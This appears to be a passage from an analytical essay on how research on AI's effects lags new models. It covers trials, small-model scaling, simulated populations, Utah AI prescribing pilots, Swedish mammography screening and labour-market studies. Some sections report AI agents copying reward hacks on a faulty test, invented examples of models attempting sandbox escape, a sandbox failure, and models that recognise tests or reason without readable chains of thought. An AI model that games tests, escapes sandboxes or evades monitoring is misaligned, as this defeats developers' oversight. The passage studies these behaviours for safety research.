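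Interference matters less here, because a single successful attacker can do enormous harm regardless of what others do. The more serious limitation is that the trial measured averages. If AI enabled one novice in 1,000 to succeed who would otherwise have failed, a group of 77 would have a 93% chance of containing no such person. A determined attacker might also work for years, or with others. But the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to find.

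### How quickly the results age

A difficulty with most of these trials is that they take longer than the interval between new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before Hong's trial ended, and the participants with AI received access to it. Claude Opus 4.1 followed with four days left. By the time the results came out, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models.

| Trial | Start | First results | Lag |
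|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first trial | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| METR, second trial | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | December 2024 | July 2025 | 7 months |
| Hong and colleagues | June 2025 | February 2026 | 8 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | October 2025 | June 2026 | 8 months |

The median lag is seven months, not counting the time to design a trial, get ethical approval and raise money. Journal publication adds to the lag. The trial with 19 models appeared in *Science* a year after it began (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*). The model may also be old when the trial starts. GPT-4 had been out for 16 months when Bastani and colleagues first posted their paper, and for more than two years when a journal published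 it.

Findings about people should stay true for longer than findings about how good AI tools are. METR's first result described the tools of early 2025, and within a year METR thought that AI was probably speeding programmers up. Students, by contrast, will probably still learn little from copying answers, however good the answers get. Hackenburg and colleagues have already found the link between persuasion and the number of factual claims again with much newer models.

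A pause in new models would help with the lag, though six months is slightly shorter than the median lag. A team that started on the first day would publish about a month after the pause ended. In practice it would have a little longer, because companies would first release the models they had already finished, so the useful period for researchers would start and end later than the halt in training. A halt to pretraining alone would help less, because companies could keep changing their models in other ways, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

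A waiting period might serve some trials nearly as well. Four weeks of conversations, as in the trials by Fang and Kirk, would fit into the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed, but not into Anthropic's current 14 days. Researchers would need access to the model during the wait, and someone would have to judge whether the model was safe to give to volunteers.

A pause would not bring people who refuse to work without AI back into experiments. People would keep adopting existing models during the pause, so a control group would be harder to recruit at the end than at the beginning. Six months would also be too short to repeat the ten-month follow-up on persuasion or the year-long study of AI companions.

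Researchers could reduce the lag without a pause by repeating the same trial for each new model, with the questions, approvals and participants already in place. A persuasive conversation takes about 14 minutes, so most of the seven months is spent on recruitment, scheduling and analysis, which more money could speed up. Researchers would also need companies to keep old models available, so that a new group of participants could try the old and new models side by side. Each model would add a point to a trend, as the 19 models did for persuasion, and the previous trial would still be useful after its model was out of date.

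## Experiments with small models and simulated populations

A trial with volunteers takes about seven months to produce results, and it can't include a model that nobody has trained yet. Researchers can instead test a small model in place of a large one, or use language models to simulate a population. Either may take only hours or days, but the results are useful only if the small model behaves like the large one, or the simulated population like real people.

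### What scaling laws predict

AI developers already use small models to predict one property of large ones. A scaling law relates a model's loss, its error in predicting text, to the amount of computation that went into training it:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the computation, and E is the floor, the loss that remains however much computation the developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers train a series of small models, estimate E, A and α from the results, and extend the curve to larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05, using a version of the formula without E. With that value, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

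Predictions about large models based on small ones can be very accurate. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. On one reasoning test, however, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

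A scaling law also applies only while the training method stays much the same. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, so a forecast that extended the old trend would have been badly wrong. No one knows the floor for today's models, either. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists this among the drawbacks of his proposed limit on perplexity.

Even when the loss falls smoothly, a model's abilities can change abruptly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, with only one right way to do each, and the model's average loss per step is ℓ. Its chance of getting every step right is then e^(−50ℓ). In this invented example, the loss halves with every hundredfold increase in computation:

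| Computation | Loss per step | Success on one step | Success on all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 95% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0125 | 99% | 54% |

Someone who gave the smallest model 100 attempts would have an even chance of seeing no success, and might conclude that the task was beyond models of this kind. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo similarly argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improve gradually on a finer measure.

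This is encouraging for forecasters, who can measure success on single steps in small models and calculate the chance of completing the whole task. But they have to know what the steps are. For safety, the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, because an agent that needs 50 steps to escape its sandbox stays inside if it completes only 49.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model tends to do with its abilities. Two models may predict text equally well even if only one of them cheats on its tasks. To find out whether larger models cheat more, researchers have to measure cheating directly in models of several sizes.

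### Whether safety findings carry upwards

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for small-model research. Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the model's scores on three to five tests. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic, where much of the work took place.

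The researchers then applied the best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement held for all ten faults. One likely reason is that most of the methods build their training examples from the model's own answers, so a larger model gets examples that suit it.

Still, Chen and colleagues tested only one 4.7-fold increase in size, and a model 100 times as large is about three such increases away. They did get good results on much larger models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but in those tests the agents searched for a new method from scratch. For Opus 4.8, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours finding a set of 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training. This shows that the search works on a large model, but it doesn't show that a fix found on a small model would work there too. Developers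 can only repeat the search once the large model exists, which is a point in favour of Bostrom's late pause.

An earlier project did try to take a method from small models to full scale, but the attempt failed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AIs smarter than themselves. Their weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and their strong one 4 billion. They scored each method from 0 (the strong model ended up no better than the weak one) to 1 (it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers). Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days.

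Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out the large model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of doing so. But they also found that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. A second idea worked on chat and mathematics but failed on code, even at the original model size.

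OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes another finding that weakened at larger scale. Tice and colleagues had reported that models behaved worse after training on stories about badly behaved AIs and better after training on stories about well-behaved ones. OpenAI repeated the experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one version on 230,000 documents about good AIs, one on as many about bad AIs, and one on neither, then gave all three its usual training in reasoning.

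On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues used, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad stories had similar effects on most tests. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI couldn't distinguish the three versions on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples.

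Model size may not explain all of this, because OpenAI also changed the later training and the tests, and either change could have removed the effect. Small-model results are still hard to apply to frontier models, which differ from small research models in all of these ways at once. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their fixes survive the extensive RL that frontier models undergo.

Their success also depended on tests that could distinguish good fixes from bad ones. Many other alignment problems have no such test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents working on these problems will produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers might then train the next model wrongly believing they know how to make it safe.

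### OpenAI's smaller runs

In August, while its largest RL run was on hold after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planned to use smaller runs to learn how the model might behave. This is a sensible way to find faults in the training itself. For example, if a badly written grader rewards cheating, engineers can often spot the problem in a small run and fix the grader before the large run begins.

Small runs are a much worse guide to harm that takes skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model tries to escape in 10% of tests but succeeds in only 1% of those attempts, so it escapes in 0.1% of tests. A larger, better-behaved model tries in only 2% of tests but succeeds half the time, so it escapes in 1% of tests, ten times as often as the small one. Researchers who counted only the escapes in small runs would learn almost nothing about the large model. They should count attempts and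 measure skill separately, although a larger model may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well because of it.

Small runs can also miss dangers that take time to appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on one problem for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and later restored some access. A short training run with short tasks would probably not have revealed these failures, just as a run with a few agents would not have revealed what 1,200 could do together.

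In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist describes the company's large training runs as experiments and writes that "we are sometimes surprised by their results" (Pachocki, 2026). He doubts that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. A safeguard that works on today's models also may not work on later ones. For example, Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought, partly because the models can now do more without writing out their reasoning.

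The early part of the large run might be a better small experiment. The developer can save the model after, say, a tenth of the training, test it thoroughly and continue only if the results are good. The model and training method stay the same, and only the amount of training differs. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. In August it began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and in September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The paper acknowledges that such documents are hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

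If a model is tested only during training, it may already be dangerous by then, so safety depends on the sandbox. OpenAI's sandbox failed in September because of a configuration error, which smaller runs to study a model's behaviour could not have predicted.

### Language models in place of people

Researchers also use language models to stand in for people. In the simplest version, they tell a model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, and ask it a survey question. They repeat this with thousands of invented people and treat the answers as a poll. To simulate an experiment, they show different versions of a message to different invented people and compare the answers.

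Two projects from 2024 made simulating populations look promising. For one of them, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. The models matched people's answers to a large social survey about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own answers about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore rated the models 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers.

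In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments to predict the results, which included 476 measured effects. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was no lower for unpublished experiments, so GPT-4 can't simply have remembered the results.

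A high correlation means that the model ranks messages well by how effective they are. It may still be wrong about how large the effects are, or whether there is any effect at all. In a 2025 study in *Nature Computational Science*, Cui, Li and Zhou used three language models to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but usually exaggerated them. Where the original study had found no effect, the models still produced a statistically significant one 68% to 83% of the time.

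These figures are much worse together than they look separately. Taking the middle of each range, a simulation finds an effect 77% of the time when people show one and 75.5% of the time when they don't. If a researcher thought an idea had an even chance of being right, a positive result from a simulation should raise that to 50.5%. (This is slightly unfair to the models, since some of the original studies may have missed a real effect.)

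One likely reason for the false alarms is that simulated people are too alike. James Bisbee and colleagues found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that ChatGPT's answers to political questions varied less than real people's. When answers vary little, even a tiny difference between two groups looks statistically significant. Simulating more people doesn't correct the model's errors. A simulated poll of a million people has almost no margin of error, compared with about 3 percentage points for a real poll of 1,000, but if the model is wrong about the public by 5 points, the simulated poll will be too.

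The choice of model also matters. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work in which different models gave significantly different answers when given the same description of a person. Economists should be less swayed than other people by whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss, but only one model showed this. The earlier researchers responded by scoring their simulated people against eight classic experiments and adjusting them until they showed the right amount of bias. This fixes the known errors, but a simulation tuned to old experiments may still be wrong about a new one.

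It is more useful to know which effects from human experiments a model reproduces. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) presents HumanStudy-Bench, a benchmark that rebuilds published experiments, runs them on simulated participants and compares the results with the published ones, one hypothesis at a time. A researcher could then trust a simulation that relied only on effects the model had reproduced.

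However, simulations are hardest to check when they study the consequences of AI, because that is where there are the fewest human results to compare with. The models that simulate people were trained on text about a society that had little AI in it. In the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's effect on people's opinions faded in the weeks and months after the conversation, but simulated people don't live through that time and so can't forget. And if one language model tries to persuade another that is playing a voter, the experiment may mainly measure what persuades language models.

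One advantage of simulations over randomised trials is that researchers can give a new tool to everyone at once. If everyone in the imaginary town of job seekers used the AI that writes application letters, nobody would gain an advantage. But that result follows from the number of vacancies, which the researcher chose. The difficult question is how employers would respond, and the behaviour of simulated employers is only a guess.

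For now, the safest use of simulated people is to test a study before real people take part, as *UnexpectedParrots* does. If simulated participants misread a question, real ones might too, and the researcher can rewrite it the same afternoon. This could shorten a seven-month trial by a few weeks, and nobody would have to trust a simulated result.

### Populations of AI agents

Researchers can directly observe how AI agents behave in groups by running experiments with them. The agents can be the same models that companies use, and hundreds of them may be the whole population of interest. Researchers can also measure interference, the effect of one participant's treatment on another's outcome, which spoils many trials with people.

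In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, and correct code failed it. An agent could pass only by writing code to fool the test, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or accept the failure.

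Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether each had passed. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A developer that tested these agents only one at a time would have thought them fairly honest.

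Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer let through only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record also cheated. Reading it may have given them the idea to cheat, as well as the impression that cheating was allowed. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat; a single warning that named the faulty test reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. But once a cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

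Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread through a larger organisation. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 others were always honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents were copies of one model and Vaid chose their neighbours, so it is much less plausible than in a study of people that cheats simply chose each other's company.

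Some agents must have started cheating by themselves or copied others who had. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, but only six of the 191 unplanted agents (3%) could have seen it. But when Vaid used a second programming problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

The model matters just as much. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. It is therefore too broad to conclude that AI agents copy cheating, but several widely used models do so readily in programming tasks with a faulty test. Developers can now cheaply check a new model for this before thousands of copies start working together.

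Vaid explains the results with research on social norms, which has found that people are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it and get away with it. That may explain why the agents cheated, since they learned from human writing. But the experiments included no people, so they are not evidence that 94% of programmers would copy a colleague's cheat or that one warning would stop most of them.

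Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which some AI agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. The agents search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. Because the researchers invented the customers and their wishes, they could calculate how well each purchase served the customer. The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search tool showed them the right businesses, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer.

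This is direct evidence of a fault in the AI agents of 2025, and a test with one buyer and one seller would miss it. The simulation doesn't show how the bias would affect a real economy. Businesses might spend their money on faster replies instead of better products, or real customers, whom the simulation lacks, might notice the bad purchases and stop using the agents. A developer might also remove the bias from its next model before many people had delegated their shopping.

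## Pilots, staged releases and data from deployed systems

Only real use can show how patients, employers and students respond to AI. Governments and companies can limit the danger by starting with a few closely supervised users, but a small pilot reveals only common effects. Records of a product that millions of people use can reveal rare effects and changes across a whole economy, but only after those people have been exposed to the danger.

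### Utah's prescribing pilots

Since October 2026, adults in Utah with acne that is not severe have been able to get a prescription from an AI without visiting a doctor. Nolla Health's system looks at photographs of the face and medical information, then chooses from an approved list of treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample once a week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

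The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter initial rules, under which two doctors must independently approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the AI's decisions must match doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should make it refuse to prescribe. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription.

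Having doctors approve prescriptions first is a good way to begin, because they can count the AI's mistakes before those mistakes reach patients. But we can't learn much about rare harms from so few patients. If a harm affects a proportion p of patients, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this rule of thumb the rule of three, and it also applied to Astra's perfect test score. If none of the first 100 patients is harmed, the true rate could still be about 3%. If none of the first 500 is harmed, it could still be 0.6%.

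| Patients treated | Highest rate consistent with no cases | Chance of seeing any case of a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. The rule assumes somebody would have noticed the harm if it had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long, when a study records no harms.

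The record on hard stops would be weaker still, because most patients don't have a condition that should trigger one. Suppose 5% of applicants do (an invented figure). The first 100 patients would include about five of them, and an AI that missed 45% of such conditions would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. Even if the AI correctly refused all 25 such patients among the first 500, that would be consistent with a miss rate of 11%. Utah could learn much more by sending the system several hundred fictional patients who should all be refused. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already tests and attacks products before approving them, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

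Even so, the acne pilot isn't reckless. The treatments are mild, and the state excluded pills and high-risk patients because it knew the evidence would be thin. But success with acne creams would provide very little evidence about whether an AI could safely prescribe heart drugs.

In an older pilot in Utah, an AI made by Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026, with doctors checking every decision in the first phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others. So in about one request in 15, the AI would have renewed a prescription that a doctor wanted to look into further.

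Whether 91% agreement is good depends on how often doctors agree with each other. The State of Utah told its medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is fairly reassuring, but doctors who have approved hundreds of sensible recommendations may read the next one less carefully, which would raise the agreement rate without making the AI any better.

The state has also tightened the test for ending full supervision. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. If there had been ten groups of equal size, the old rule could have let the AI renew a whole group of medicines without full supervision after only 25 prescriptions in that group.

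The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state signed it, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing everything. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, though most measures of benefit were scheduled for later. Neither pilot appears to choose at random who gets the AI, so even good results would not show whether patients did better than they would have with a doctor or with no treatment.

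### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial of AI in Swedish breast cancer screening had a comparison group and a large sample, both of which Utah's pilots lack. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to have their scans read with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

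Radiologists working with AI caught 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Their screen-reading workload also fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The main question was whether AI would miss dangerous cancers. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. This is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI narrowly met their standard.

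Even 106,000 women were too few to show that AI reduces interval cancers. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%. Numbers this large are normal when a harm is rare and also happens without AI, because researchers have to detect a change in how often it happens, which takes far more people than noticing that it has happened at all.

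The trial was also staged, in a sense, because researchers checked safety partway through and could have stopped if AI had been missing cancers. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the check came after the first 80,033 women, when the AI group had 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.1.

The trial took nearly five years, from the first woman joining in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026, so a six-month pause would have covered about a tenth of it. By then the software had changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists detected at screening, up from 87.1% for the version in the trial. The newer version was no better at flagging the scans of women who later developed interval cancers. The update therefore probably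 does no harm, but nobody has repeated the trial with it.

### Regulatory sandboxes and staged release

Utah's pilots take place in a regulatory sandbox, where a government temporarily relaxes a rule for one company and observes the results. The company proposes safeguards, which outside clinicians and the licensing authority review, and the state publishes the final agreement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length, and the state can end it at any time.

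Companies remain responsible for mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. But a state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether the acne system is a medical device that needed US Food and Drug Administration approval before the pilot started.

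Other governments have adopted the idea. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, lists sandboxes in Texas, Arizona and Delaware, and a bill by Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI developers get waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. A product could spread through a whole industry in ten years, so it is hard to call a waiver that long an experiment.

The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every member state to have an AI sandbox running by August 2026, and Spain began a trial version well before that. Companies in a sandbox test a product under supervision before selling it. Regulators don't fine a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith, but the company remains liable for any damage. At the end, it receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. This is closer to preparing a product for the market than to Utah's attempt to find out whether a rule should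 change.

There is little evidence on whether sandboxes make products safer. In the best-known evaluation, economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that British financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering a sandbox. This shows that investors like sandboxes, but not that sandboxes protect customers. To measure safety, a regulator would have to compare products that went through a sandbox with similar ones that didn't, and account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to apply.

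AI developers use staged release for general models too, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's hacking abilities. Early users can report faults before a model reaches everyone else, but they may differ from later users. Invited security professionals are unlikely to attempt what a criminal would, and the first hundred patients to try an AI doctor are probably younger and healthier than the next hundred thousand. In Utah's case, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, also worries that once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny. A product that passes each stage should arguably go back a stage when its model changes.

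### When AI suddenly disappears

An accident or a regulator sometimes removes AI from a whole population at once. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service was unavailable there until 28 April. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out that a randomised experiment of this kind across an economy is improbable because it would deprive businesses of something useful.

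Economists compared Italian programmers with programmers in countries where ChatGPT still worked:

Effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

In an invented example, if the proportion of Italians sharing code on a given day fell from 30% to 27% while the proportion elsewhere fell from 32% to 31%, the ban's estimated effect would be −2 percentage points. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

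Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. Output here meant new software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day only 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, nor did the output of users without an affiliation.

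The same economists later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and in which the 50% fall no longer appears. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the two working days after the ban, perhaps because they no longer had to fix ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers did slightly worse on routine tasks.

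Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and found that losing ChatGPT lowered output by 6.4%. Beginners benefited most from having it, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages during the ban.

The longer study is more convincing for work that takes weeks to finish, since Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only the four working days before the ban began with the four after, just before Easter. But over a longer period, unrelated events are more likely to affect one country, as the large strikes in France did that spring. Many Italians also used virtual private networks to get around the ban, and the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot was still available. All three papers therefore estimate the effect of losing one AI product while others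 remained available. Anyone who relied on the first version, published while the ban was still in force, would have badly misjudged the effect of restricting AI.

Outages are shorter versions of the same experiment. A team of accounting researchers found that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was lower during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023. Singapore Management University reports the drop as about 6% on one page and roughly 10% on another. Either would be surprisingly large for a product less than a year old. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, uses 21 outages to study whether AI makes small investors follow each other. It compares each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

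Financial markets are a good place to look for effects that grow or reverse with adoption. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI first makes markets more efficient by helping investors understand information. As more investors consult similar AIs, they also make the same mistakes at the same time, and the market eventually gets worse. If the model is right, a pilot with a few investors would find a benefit even though adoption across the whole market would do harm.

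Researchers can use outages to detect such effects because an outage hits every user at once. However, an investor who loses ChatGPT for two hours may just wait for it to return. Outages don't show how people would trade if they had never had AI, or what they will do after relying on it for ten years.

### Tracing AI use in ordinary records

Researchers can also study AI use through work that people have already done. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in which researchers trained a model to recognise AI-written code. In the United States, the share of AI-assisted code rose from around 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% at the end of 2024. By then, AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6%, but only experienced programmers gained, even though beginners used AI more. Bonabi and colleagues had found larger gains in output for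 beginners, so neither result is a safe basis for predicting who will gain from the next tool.

One difficulty is determining when someone started using AI. Suppose a scientist publishes six papers a year, and researchers date their first use of AI to the month of their first abstract that looks AI-written. That month must contain at least one paper, while an average month contains half a paper, so the scientist's output will seem to jump on adopting AI even if AI made no difference. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet raised this objection to a study of scientists' productivity. In reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) accepts that the bias is possible but reports that the link remains when measured in several other ways, and that the same tests find no such link in data from before ChatGPT. The original study had already warned against treating the size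 of the link as AI's effect.

Comparing groups with different exposure to AI avoids having to establish when each person first used it. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in which ChatGPT could easily do the students' work with courses in which it couldn't, before and after its release. But teachers also changed their rules and grading after 2022. Grades could also rise while students learned less, as practice scores did in the Turkish mathematics trial.

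### Pay and jobs

The most important records for measuring economic disruption are employment and wage records. Two large studies seem to have opposite results.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of their earnings and hours. According to *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), use was widespread and users were more likely to report new tasks and reorganised work, but earnings and hours had not changed. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 2%.

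*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used US records from ADP, a payroll company that covers millions of workers. It reported a 13% relative decline since late 2022 in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline, and pay changed little.

These findings can both be true. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 80 of them aged 22 to 25. If employers don't replace ten of the young workers who leave, employment falls by about 13% among the young but only 1% overall, and the other 990 workers may keep the same pay and hours. A survey of people with jobs would also miss graduates who never got one.

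The two studies also make different comparisons. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who used AI with workers who didn't. If AI lowered pay for everyone in an occupation, this comparison would miss the drop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations, so they could detect a loss shared by everyone in one of them. But they could also wrongly attribute to AI a loss that had another cause.

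Critics of the American study can attribute the decline it found to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, or to technology companies having hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a general hiring freeze, but this does not fully account for a firm that stops recruiting junior programmers because it has too many of them. If AI is responsible, the decline should spread to exposed jobs outside technology and should not reverse when interest rates fall.

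The Danish result also offers limited reassurance, because it covers 2023 and 2024, when AI was weaker and employers had barely begun to use it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), based on companies' ChatGPT records, argues that firms still have to discover where the technology fits into their work, and that adopting it does not necessarily change productivity right away.

### Harm that appears too late

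A study detects harm only after somebody has suffered it, whether it covers 100 patients or a million payroll records. This may be acceptable for harms that appear quickly and stop when the product is withdrawn. For example, doctors can stop prescribing an acne cream if it causes a rash.

Staged release is much less protective when harms are slow to appear. If a product's users double every month and a harm takes six months to appear, there are 64 times as many users by the time it shows up in the first ones. Interval cancers can take two years to appear. A company could make each stage last at least as long as the slowest harm it worries about takes to appear, but few AI products would survive commercially if every new version had to wait two years.

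Staged release also can't prevent harm that begins inside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

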